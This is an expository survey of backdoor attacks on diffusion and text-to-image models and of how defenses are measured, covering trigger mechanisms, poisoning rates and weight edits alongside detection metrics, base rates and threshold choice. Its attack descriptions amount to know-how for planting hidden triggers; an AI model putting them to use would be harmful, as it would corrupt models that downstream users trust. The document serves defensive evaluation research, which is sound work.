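# Measuring defenses against backdoored diffusion models: detection, trigger recovery, cleaning and cost

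## Backdoored diffusion models and the jobs a defense can do

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, is a widely used example. A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in such a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern in the starting noise, or a character, word or phrase in the prompt. The model generates a normal image from a clean input, which has no trigger, and the attacker's target from a triggered input. The target might be one particular picture, or a cat when the prompt asked for a dog.

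Few people can afford to train a large diffusion model, so many download one from a site such as Hugging Face and use it as it is or fine-tune it. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) bases its threat model on this practice. It assumes that the user computes a quality score on the downloaded model's images and keeps the model if the score matches what the publisher advertised. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. But the user computes it on images generated from clean inputs, and a backdoored model behaves well on those. A good FID is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and defenses have to use other evidence. Which evidence they use, and how to measure whether they worked, depends on how the models generate images and which parts of that process the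 attacks alter.

### From noise to image

The standard design is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). To train one, a developer takes a real image x₀ and mixes in Gaussian noise over T steps, typically 1,000. After t steps the mixture is

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ²) ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1 for every pixel value, and aₜ is a fixed schedule that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. By step T almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives xₜ and the step number and learns to predict ε, with the squared error of the prediction as its loss.

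Generation reverses the noising steps. A sampler, the program that repeatedly calls the network, draws a starting picture from N(0, I), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every pixel value. The network predicts the noise in the picture. The sampler subtracts a small part of that prediction, rescales the result, adds a little fresh noise and passes the slightly cleaner picture back to the network. The picture after T rounds is the generated image. Faster samplers need far fewer rounds. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) can use about 50, and several others treat the whole denoising process as an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and solve it in large steps.

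A basic DDPM generates random images of the kind in its training data. Text-to-image models let the user steer the output with a prompt. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three modules. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller latent representation and expands them again. The U-Net, a network that takes the text vectors as an extra input, predicts the noise to remove from the latent representation.

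The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Wang, Guo and colleagues explain in *EvilEdit* (2024) that learned matrices project each token's vector into a key and a value. Each position in the noisy latent supplies a query. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the similarity scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. A position whose query matches the key for "dog" receives mostly the value for "dog".

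The sampler then strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step it runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and combines the two noise predictions:

prediction = empty + s × (prompt − empty)

The guidance scale s is at least 1. At s = 1, the formula gives the plain prediction for the prompt. A larger s exaggerates the prompt's effect on the prediction, including the effect of any trigger in the prompt.

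### Triggers in the starting noise

Diffusion models without prompts take only noise as input, and Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion attack puts the trigger there. It shifts the starting distribution from N(0, I) to N(r, I) by adding a picture r to the noise. In one demonstration, a model that normally generates celebrity faces produces a picture of a cat when the noise contains the trigger, a pair of eyeglasses.

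A shifted start is useless to the attacker unless the network has learned a second path, from shifted noise to the target. BadDiffusion defines that path by carrying the shift through every step:

x′ₜ = aₜ x′₀ + (1 − aₜ) r + √(1 − aₜ²) ε

Here x′₀ is the target, and the middle term is the only addition to the ordinary formula. When generation begins, aₜ is close to 0 and the picture is r plus noise. At the step where aₜ = 0.5, the picture is half target and half r, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. At the end, aₜ is 1 and only the target remains.

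The network learns both paths, and the starting noise determines which one it follows. The attacker doesn't need to change the sampler, so a victim who runs standard code still gets the target whenever the noise contains the trigger. Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the training data was enough, and that an attacker could fine-tune a clean model for a few passes through the data instead of training one from scratch.

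In *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023), triggered sampling starts from a different distribution, N(μ, γ²I), with μ = (1 − γ)δ for a trigger image δ and a γ between 0 and 1. This blends trigger and noise in a fixed proportion, so triggered noise has a shifted mean and a narrower spread than clean noise. The trigger may be a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, or a patch, such as a white square. The target may be a single image or any image from a chosen class. Triggered noise needs its own sampling procedure, which the attacker has to switch to manually (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023, *Elijah*). A test that runs only the standard sampler therefore doesn't test TrojDiff as it was designed to work.

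BadDiffusion fails with ODE samplers such as DDIM. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) traced the failure to a factor of one half that appears in the ODE form of the sampling equation but not in the random form, and derived a general correction term for the shift. VillanDiffusion covers DDPMs, score-based models (a related family that adds noise without fading the image) and many standard samplers.

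An and colleagues noticed that in all three of these attacks, the average triggered picture at every step differs from the average clean one by some multiple of the trigger. Their defense, Elijah, relies on this pattern.

### Triggers in the prompt

Text-to-image models have more components that an attacker can alter. The RickRolling attack, from *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), changes only the text encoder. Its trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic o that looks just like a Latin one. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the encoder outputs the vectors of a different prompt or adds an attribute to the one the user typed. BadT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, changes the U-Net instead.

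*Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) plants backdoors by misusing methods for teaching a model a new concept from a handful of pictures. One version of the attack, called PaaS, uses Textual Inversion and changes the text-encoder side, while another uses DreamBooth and changes the U-Net. EvilEdit, by Wang and colleagues, needs neither training nor data. It edits the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, 2.2% of the model's parameters, in about a second.

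VillanDiffusion also has a prompt version, which leaves the text encoder unchanged. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an attack that alters cross-attention under semantic conditions, whereas earlier attacks respond to a particular character or phrase. Any defense that searches for one suspicious token will probably struggle against this attack.

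A defender has to consider which part of the model an attack changes. RickRolling changes the text encoder and EvilEdit changes the U-Net, so checking the weights of only one of these components could catch one attack but would miss the other.

### Five kinds of target

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine attacks and four defenses, sort the possible targets into five types:

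- Fixed image: the model generates one preset picture, whatever else the input contains.
- Patch: the picture follows the prompt but carries a preset pattern, either in one place or faintly over the whole image.
- Added object: a prompt for a dog yields a dog and a zebra, or three dogs.
- Replaced object: a cat appears where the dog should be, and the rest of the scene stays.
- Added style: the scene stays but turns into, for instance, a black-and-white photo.

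No single test of success fits all five. When the target is a fixed image, the test is the mean squared error between the pixels of the output and those of the preset picture. This doesn't work when the target is "a cat", because countless different pictures would be correct, so a human or machine judge has to look at each image. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of triggered inputs whose output the judge accepts as showing the target. A judge that can recognize a cat may not be able to recognize a style, and Zhai and colleagues trained three separate classifiers to score the patch, object and style versions of BadT2I. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate could describe their attack at all, and started from a measure of how similar the encoder's outputs become for different triggered prompts.

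The types also differ in what should happen to the rest of the prompt. It should disappear when the target is a fixed image, but survive when the target is a patch, an object or a style, because losing it makes the attack easy to notice. Lin and colleagues therefore report a preservation success rate (PSR), the share of prompt details unrelated to the target that still appear in an image made from a triggered prompt. They tested several attacks on the same task, turning dogs into cats, with GPT-4o as judge. RickRolling produced the cat in 96.8% of cases but kept only 5.5% of the other details, while EvilEdit produced it in 61.1% and kept about 85%. Despite its higher success rate, RickRolling mostly failed as a discreet object swap.

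Target type affects defenses too. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* that earlier detectors assume the trigger dominates the output, so changing the other words in the prompt should barely change the image. This assumption holds when the target is a fixed image. When the target is only a patch or one object, changing the other words changes most of the picture, so these detectors lose the signal they rely on.

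### What a defender can do, and with what

Model-level detection decides whether a model is backdoored, ideally before anyone deploys it. Elijah does this for noise triggers, and requires the model's weights and a set of models known to be clean. It recovers a candidate trigger, adds it to random noise and generates a batch of images. If the images are nearly alike and look like pictures rather than noise, the model is suspect. A defender willing to flag 5% of clean models by mistake sets the cutoff so that 5% of the known clean models are flagged. A defender who also has models backdoored by some other attack can instead train a small classifier on the clean and backdoored models.

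Input-level detection happens later, while the model is in use, and examines one prompt or one noise sample. NaviT2I, which Zhai and colleagues propose, needs the weights and a few benign samples but no knowledge of the attack. It masks the words of a prompt one at a time, measures how much the network's internal activations change at the first generation step, and flags the prompt if some word stands out. Other detectors use only the model's inputs and outputs. UFID, as Lin and colleagues describe it, randomly alters the input to expose the backdoor. A test that only submits altered inputs and compares the resulting images needs, in principle, only query access (the ability to send inputs and receive images), but it requires several generations per decision.

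Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself, usually by gradient descent, so the defender needs the weights. Elijah's version needs no images. It starts from a guess τ, adds τ to many samples of random noise ε, runs the network M at the first generation step only, and adjusts τ to make this quantity small:

‖ average of M(ε + τ, T) − λτ ‖

Trigger recovery relies on the shift. On clean noise, the network's predictions average about zero. On triggered noise, they should shift toward the trigger by an amount λ, which An and colleagues set to 0.5 for DDPMs. The recovered trigger is a pattern the size of the model's input. Triggers in prompts are much harder to search for, because the space of possible texts is vast and the model has several modules. T2IShield, a defense for text-to-image models that Lin and colleagues include in their benchmark, looks for unusual attention patterns in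 a prompt and then locates the trigger inside it. This is a narrower task, and the defender must already have a triggered prompt.

Cleaning changes the model's weights so that the trigger stops working. The defender needs access to those weights, some idea of the trigger, and often data to protect the model's ordinary behavior. Elijah trains the model to respond to noise containing the recovered trigger as it responds to noise without it. It uses a frozen copy of the original model as the reference, because otherwise the clean behavior could drift toward the backdoored behavior. An and colleagues report that images generated by the model itself worked about as well for this training as 10% of the real clean data. T2IShield instead edits the model so that it treats the text trigger as an empty string. Both methods produce a new model, which may perform worse than the original on inputs without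 the trigger.

Prompt perturbation requires the least from the defender, who only has to control the text on its way to the model. A program rewrites every prompt before generation to try to break any trigger in it. The version by Chew and colleagues, as Lin and colleagues describe it, has four variants, which replace words with synonyms, translate the prompt from English into Spanish, replace look-alike characters with Latin ones, or delete, swap and insert characters at random. The defense doesn't reveal whether the original prompt contained a trigger. It also rewrites clean prompts, so any loss of meaning affects ordinary users too.

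Published labels do not always match these distinctions. Lin and colleagues use "input-level" for both prompt perturbation and TERD, a defense against noise triggers that tests both single inputs and whole models. A defense's output is a better guide than its label to how to measure it. The main score for both kinds of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half.

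| Job | Output | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level detection | A score or verdict for each model | AUROC over clean and backdoored models, and the share of each that the detector flags |
| Input-level detection | A score or verdict for each prompt or noise sample | AUROC over clean and triggered inputs, and the share of each that the detector flags |
| Trigger inversion | A candidate trigger | Distance to the true trigger, and whether the candidate activates the backdoor |
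| Cleaning | A model with new weights | Fall in attack success, and change in FID and prompt accuracy on clean inputs |
| Prompt perturbation | A rewritten prompt | Fall in attack success, and how well images from rewritten clean prompts match the originals |

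## How detection is scored: AUROC, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for a model or an input and flag it if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC measures how well the scores separate backdoored cases from clean ones across all possible thresholds. Once a threshold is chosen, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it flags. A detector with a high AUROC can still be of little use at any threshold a defender could accept.

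### From scores to a curve

Suppose a detector gives four clean prompts the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four triggered prompts the scores 0.35, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the triggered prompts and none of the clean ones, so the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 0%. Lowering the threshold to just below 0.35 flags the remaining triggered prompt but also the clean prompt at 0.4, which raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 25%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. AUROC is the area under this curve.

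Here the curve is a staircase. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by a quarter at each triggered prompt and moves right by a quarter at each clean one. The area under it is made up of four columns, one for each clean prompt. Each column's height is the share of triggered prompts that scored above that clean prompt. The column for the clean prompt at 0.4 has height ¾, because the triggered prompt at 0.35 scored lower. The other three have height 1. The area is ¼ × (¾ + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.9375.

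Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 16 ways to pair a triggered prompt with a clean one, and the triggered prompt has the higher score in 15 of them; 15/16 is 0.9375. If two scores tie, the threshold passes both prompts at once, the curve runs diagonally, and the pair adds half as much area as a correctly ordered one. Writing s_b for the score of a random backdoored case and s_c for that of a random clean case:

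AUROC = P(s_b > s_c) + ½ P(s_b = s_c)

In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists, who used ROC curves to compare scanners. They stressed that it holds whatever the distributions of the two sets of scores. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors whose scores have different scales. But an evaluator who computes AUROC separately for each model can't tell from it whether one threshold works across models. Suppose clean prompts score up to 0.4 on one model and triggered prompts score at least 0.6, while on another model every score is ten times as large. AUROC is a perfect 1 on both, but a threshold of 0.5, which works on the first model, would flag almost every clean prompt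 on the second.

### What the area leaves out

AUROC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, but a defender can use only a small part of that range. For example, detectors A and B could both have an AUROC of 0.95. A ranks 90% of triggered prompts above every clean prompt and scatters the other 10% at random among the clean ones. B ranks all triggered prompts above 95% of the clean prompts but below the remaining 5%. At a threshold that flags 1% of clean prompts, A catches about 90% of the triggered prompts and B catches none.

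Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found a similar failure in privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. One simple attack guesses "yes" when the model's loss on the example is low. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no training examples. They note that more than half of an AUROC can come from the region where the FPR is above 50%. They recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the region below 1% easier to see.

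The choice of score can also change which method ranks first. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), a method based on quantile regression performed best at low FPR on every dataset, but the AUROC results were inconclusive, and another method had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10. Partial AUROC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve, is a compromise. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses partial AUROC and TPR at low FPR as its primary scores and full AUROC as a supplement.

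The same argument applies to backdoor detection because false alarms are a serious problem there too. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for backdoored language models, had AUROCs between 0.929 and 0.974 on four attacks. At the threshold that caught 95% of triggered queries, it also flagged between 3.3% and 9.7% of clean ones. Whether that false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many clean queries a service receives and what happens to the flagged ones.

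An average over attacks can hide a detector's failure on one of them. If ten attacks contribute equally many triggered prompts and share one set of clean prompts, the pooled AUROC is the average of the ten separate AUROCs. A detector that perfectly separates triggered from clean prompts for nine attacks but does no better than chance on the tenth scores 0.95. The missed attack may well be the one that matters, since an attacker who knows the detector can choose it. Such gaps are likely with diffusion models because their backdoors can have very different targets. Reporting a separate result for every attack, and showing the worst one prominently, keeps the average from hiding these failures.

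### Accuracy, F1 and base rates

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly. F1 combines recall, which is another name for the TPR, with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both require a threshold, so unlike AUROC, they describe an actual decision rule. They also depend on the mix of cases in the test. The table shows how one detector, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, scores on a balanced test set and on traffic in which 1 prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger.

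| | 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts | 100 triggered and 99,900 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 50 | 4,995 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm | 50% | 99.9% |

In the second column, about 98% of the alarms are false, although the detector is the same. Accuracy doesn't reflect this, and a program that never raised an alarm would score higher on it. F1 reflects the problem only if the test set has a realistic mix of triggered and clean inputs. *TED-LaST* (2025), a defense that looks for triggered inputs to image classifiers, uses precision and F1 as its main scores and sets its threshold for an FPR of 5%, which it describes as acceptable in practice. If 1 input in 1,000 had a trigger, about 98% of alarms would be false at that FPR, as in the second column,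 even with a very good TPR.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If π is the base rate, the share of cases that really are backdoored, then

share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is small, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the FPR. In the example, raising the TPR from 95% to 100% would increase that share only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the FPR from 5% to 0.1% would increase it to 49%.

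In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this calculation for a small computer network with a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also cited studies of power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) judged that machine learning had improved false alarm rates only slightly, with most still around 1 in 100.

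Nobody knows the base rate for backdoored diffusion models or triggered prompts, so the 1 in 1,000 is only illustrative. For a user who already has reason to distrust a model, the rate might be closer to 1 in 10, and the same detector's alarms would then be right 68% of the time. No single base rate is correct for every evaluation, but readers can apply their own if the evaluation reports the TPR and FPR. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists two related pitfalls: choosing a measure that ignores the need for few false alarms, and misinterpreting a suitable measure by overlooking class imbalance.

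### How much a small test can show

An AUROC from a test is an estimate, and another sample of models or prompts would give a somewhat different one. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of that variation. With an AUROC of θ, n_b backdoored cases and n_c clean cases:

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n_b − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n_b × n_c) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random backdoored cases both score higher than one random clean case. Q₂ is the probability that one random backdoored case scores higher than two random clean cases. An evaluator can estimate both from the data, or use the approximations Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). These approximations assume a particular shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave nearly the same standard error.

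For an AUROC of 0.95 measured on 30 backdoored and 30 clean models, Q₁ is 0.905, Q₂ is 0.926, and the standard error is 0.030. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.89 to 1.01, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Near 1, the uncertainty is greater below the estimate than above it, so Hanley and McNeil advise an asymmetric interval. With 300 models of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.009. For the eight prompts in the earlier example it is about 0.10, so their AUROC of 0.9375 is a very imprecise estimate. When a small test happens to give an AUROC of 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty.

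Showing that two detectors differ takes even larger samples. Hanley and McNeil calculate that if two detectors have true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 and are tested on separate samples, each sample needs 176 clean and 176 backdoored cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Testing both detectors on the same cases reduces the number needed, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The standard error of the difference must then account for that correlation, and *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how.

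All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. A thousand triggered prompts for one backdoored model can give a precise TPR for that model and trigger, but they cover only one attack. In model-level detection, each case is a whole model, so ten thousand images from 30 models still give a sample size of 30.

Small samples are a particular problem for the FPR, because a good detector may produce no false alarms at all. Suppose it flags none of 30 clean models. If the true FPR were p, the chance of seeing no false alarm would be (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 9.5%, so a true FPR of nearly 10% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who report operations without complications use about 3/n as the upper limit on the risk after n cases without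 an event. By this rule, a detector would have to pass about 300 clean cases without a false alarm to support a claim that its FPR is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim of below 0.1%.

Measuring a low false positive rate (FPR) requires many clean examples. This is practical for prompts, which are easy to collect, but hardly for diffusion models, which must be trained or fine-tuned one by one. With only 30 clean models, a single false alarm makes the measured FPR 3.3%, so a "TPR at 1% FPR" is the true positive rate (TPR) at zero false alarms.

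The upper limit isn't a safe substitute for the true FPR either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a blood test that had given about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive, which was for the newborn daughter of one of the three. The disorder affects about 1 child in 250,000. If the true FPR were zero, as observed, she would certainly be ill. Using the 3/n limit instead gives a probability of 1.8%, and using the paper's own estimate of the FPR, which also drew on expert knowledge of the test, gives 5.3%. Assuming a high FPR isn't cautious here, because it makes the illness look less likely, so Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for carrying the whole range of plausible FPRs through the calculation. For a detector with a TPR of 95%, no false alarms on 30 clean models and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, anywhere from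 1% to 100% of alarms could be real.

### Choosing a threshold

Evaluators sometimes try every threshold on the test data and report the accuracy of the best one, which can raise the reported accuracy by chance. Suppose a detector assigns random scores to 10 clean and 10 backdoored models. Its accuracy on new models is 50%, but the best threshold on the 20 test models gives an accuracy of 62%, averaged over all possible orderings of the scores. With 30 models of each kind, the average is 57%.

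Medical researchers have measured the same effect on real data. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 44,503 participants from 100 studies and repeatedly drew smaller simulated studies from the pool. In each one they chose the cutoff that maximized Youden's J (TPR minus FPR) and measured accuracy on the same participants. Studies of 100 people overstated the TPR by 6.4 percentage points on average, and studies of 1,000 by 1.8 points. About 10% of the pool had major depression, so a study of 100 contained roughly ten cases, and a few unusual scores among them could move the cutoff.

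Some backdoor papers also choose the threshold using the models they evaluate on. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) sets each method's threshold to the value that maximizes accuracy on the evaluation models, so that every method appears at its best. This treats the methods alike, but a user who has to fix the threshold in advance should expect lower accuracy. The paper also tests thresholds chosen from benign models only, which is closer to the user's situation. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) adapts SCALE-UP, an existing input-level detector, to classify whole models, and sets its threshold to maximize Youden's J on the given pool of models. This is less of a problem for an existing method, because it makes that method harder to beat.

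A defender usually has no examples of a future attack but can often get clean cases, which are enough to set a threshold. The defender scores m clean cases and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. If the next clean case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it scores above the threshold is k/(m + 1), ignoring ties. With 99 clean prompts and the threshold at the fifth-highest score, the expected FPR is 5%. With 30 clean models, the lowest expected FPR this method can guarantee is 1/31, or 3.2%, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires 999 clean cases. Elijah's cutoff for a 5% FPR follows the same approach.

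The 5% is an average over possible sets of clean cases. For any one set of 99, the true FPR typically differs from it by about 2 percentage points. A second set of clean cases, not used to choose the threshold, can measure the actual FPR, and triggered cases then give the TPR for each attack. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) follows roughly this order, reporting the AUROC of its detection score and then the TPR and FPR for different thresholds and clean-set sizes. The TPR stayed close to 100% throughout, and larger clean sets mainly reduced occasional false alarms.

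Detection scores are useful only if the clean cases tested resemble those the detector will be used on later. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for fine-tuned language models whose published FPR was measured only on models trained with one recipe. On six clean models from a wider range of training settings, the detector flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The fix seems sensible, but zero false alarms on six models is compatible with a true FPR as high as 39%. For Qwen, one of the model families tested, the threshold depends on a single clean model. A threshold set exactly at that model's score would, on average, flag half of all later clean models.

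## Testing whether a model is backdoored

A user who downloads a diffusion model does not know whether it is backdoored or, if it is, what its trigger and target are. Detectors for noise triggers therefore start with trigger inversion, which returns a candidate trigger even when the model is clean. They then compute one or two numbers from the candidate, or from a batch of images generated with it, and compare them with the values for clean models.

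### Elijah's two features

Elijah was the first detector to work this way. It generates 16 images from noise that contains the candidate trigger and computes two features from them. The uniformity score is the mean distance between the images, over all pairs:

S = average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for i ≠ j

Despite the name, a low score means the images are uniform. If the candidate activates a backdoor whose target is one fixed picture, all 16 images are nearly identical and S is close to zero. The other feature is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so it is high for noise and low for a smooth picture. An and colleagues included it because a target picture isn't noise, whereas a trigger recovered from a clean model usually makes that model generate poor images.

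If a defender has some backdoored models, Elijah uses both features in a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined by vote. If the defender has only clean models, Elijah applies the 5% cutoff to one feature at a time and flags models that score below it. With fewer than 20 clean models, rounding puts the cutoff at the lowest clean score.

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. For each attack, they trained the forest on models backdoored by the other attacks and on 80% of the clean models, and kept the remaining 20% for testing. The tested attack was therefore new to the forest, but only mildly so, since all the attacks shift the starting noise by some multiple of the trigger. The table gives the accuracies. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and CelebA-HQ contains images of faces.

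| Attack and model | Random forest | Uniformity cutoff | Total variation cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.04% | 98.23% |
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, DDPM or DDIM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 98.36% | 100% | 96.36% |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
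| VillanDiffusion, ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 98.50% |

The decimals suggest how many models each test contained. The smallest test set that can produce both 92.04% and 98.23% has 113 models, with nine errors for the uniformity cutoff and two for total variation. At that size, the six-point gap between the two cutoffs comes from seven models. For TrojDiff, 98.36% fits 60 correct out of 61, and 96.36% fits 53 out of 55. One or two models can therefore account for a difference of one or two points in this table.

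Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed backdoors. The uniformity cutoff misclassified nine of the 113 models, for an accuracy of 92.04%. An and colleagues held out only about 30 clean models in total, so at least 83 of the 113 must have been backdoored, and a program that flagged every model would have scored 73% or more. If all nine of the cutoff's errors were false alarms, its FPR was at least 30%. If all nine were missed backdoors, its FPR was zero and its TPR was at least 89%.

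### Measuring the trigger instead of the images

Elijah can fail if the recovered trigger is too inaccurate to produce the target, or if the target isn't a single picture. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) raises both objections and proposes a test that examines the recovered trigger instead of the images. In a backdoored model, the true trigger is a non-zero solution to the inversion search. A clean model should have no such solution, so the candidate trigger should end up close to zero everywhere.

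TERD measures how far the candidate is from zero with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the noise distribution that the candidate implies, N(r, γ²), with the ordinary N(0, I). For the i-th value of the image, the divergence is

dᵢ = ½ (rᵢ² + γᵢ² − 1 − ln γᵢ²)

For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, γ is 1 and dᵢ reduces to rᵢ²/2. The detector's two features are the mean and variance of dᵢ over the whole image. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the mean, while a small patch mainly raises the variance. For example, a patch that shifts 1% of the values by 1 has the same mean divergence, 0.005, as a uniform shift of 0.1 across the image, but its variance is about 0.0025 instead of zero.

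Mo and colleagues used these features to classify models in two ways. The first was a single-layer network trained on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored models with the same BadDiffusion trigger and target. The second needed only clean models, and flagged a model if either feature was more than three standard deviations above its average across 100 clean models. If the features were Gaussian, each cutoff would flag about 0.13% of clean models, but squared quantities tend to have longer upper tails, so the real rate could be higher.

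Both versions of TERD correctly classified all 100 clean models and, for each attack, all 120 backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with an FPR of up to 3% and a miss rate of up to 2.5%. The limit on the miss rate assumes 120 independent cases, but the backdoored models came from six settings with 20 models each. If models with the same setting tend to be caught or missed together, the evidence is closer to six cases, and the miss rate on a new setting could be as high as 39%. Without retraining, the same detector also made no errors on models trained on higher-resolution faces, which is reassuring.

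Mo and colleagues also ran Elijah on these models, and it did far worse than in its original evaluation. They appear to use "TPR" for the share of clean models that pass and "TNR" for the share of backdoored models caught. If so, the trained version of Elijah caught 52% of the BadDiffusion models with no false alarms. It flagged every model in the TrojDiff test, clean or backdoored. For VillanDiffusion, it caught 62% of the backdoored models but also flagged 97% of the clean ones. Mo and colleagues attribute the poor results to Elijah's recovered triggers producing poor images in some settings, which left its two features with little to measure.

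TERD is less effective against faint triggers. Multiplying a trigger by η multiplies rᵢ²/2 by η², so a trigger at a tenth of its original strength has a hundredth of the divergence. When Mo and colleagues weakened the triggers, TERD's detection rate fell at the lowest strengths, such as 0.1 for TrojDiff. They argue that weakening the trigger wouldn't help an attacker much, because clean and triggered noise would then overlap so heavily that the model's ordinary images would be visibly worse.

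### Counting similar images

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) goes back to testing the images, but compares their content instead of their pixels. Its detector passes each image through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to get a vector that reflects what the image shows. Two images count as similar if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, exceeds 0.9. The Max Similarity Cluster Ratio is roughly the share of the batch that falls into the largest group of similar images. The detector flags a model if this ratio reaches 0.5, or 50 of the 100 images for a CIFAR-10 model and 10 of 20 for a model that generates large images of faces. These thresholds are fixed, so the detector needs no other models for comparison.

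A clean model can also generate similar images if the search is free to choose the input, so similarity alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues found such "natural" triggers in clean models, and they typically produced plain colors or noise. Their inversion therefore penalizes images whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is extremely low or high. The penalty raised detection accuracy from 65% to 100% for BadDiffusion, from 51% to 97% for VillanDiffusion and from 75% to 100% for TrojDiff.

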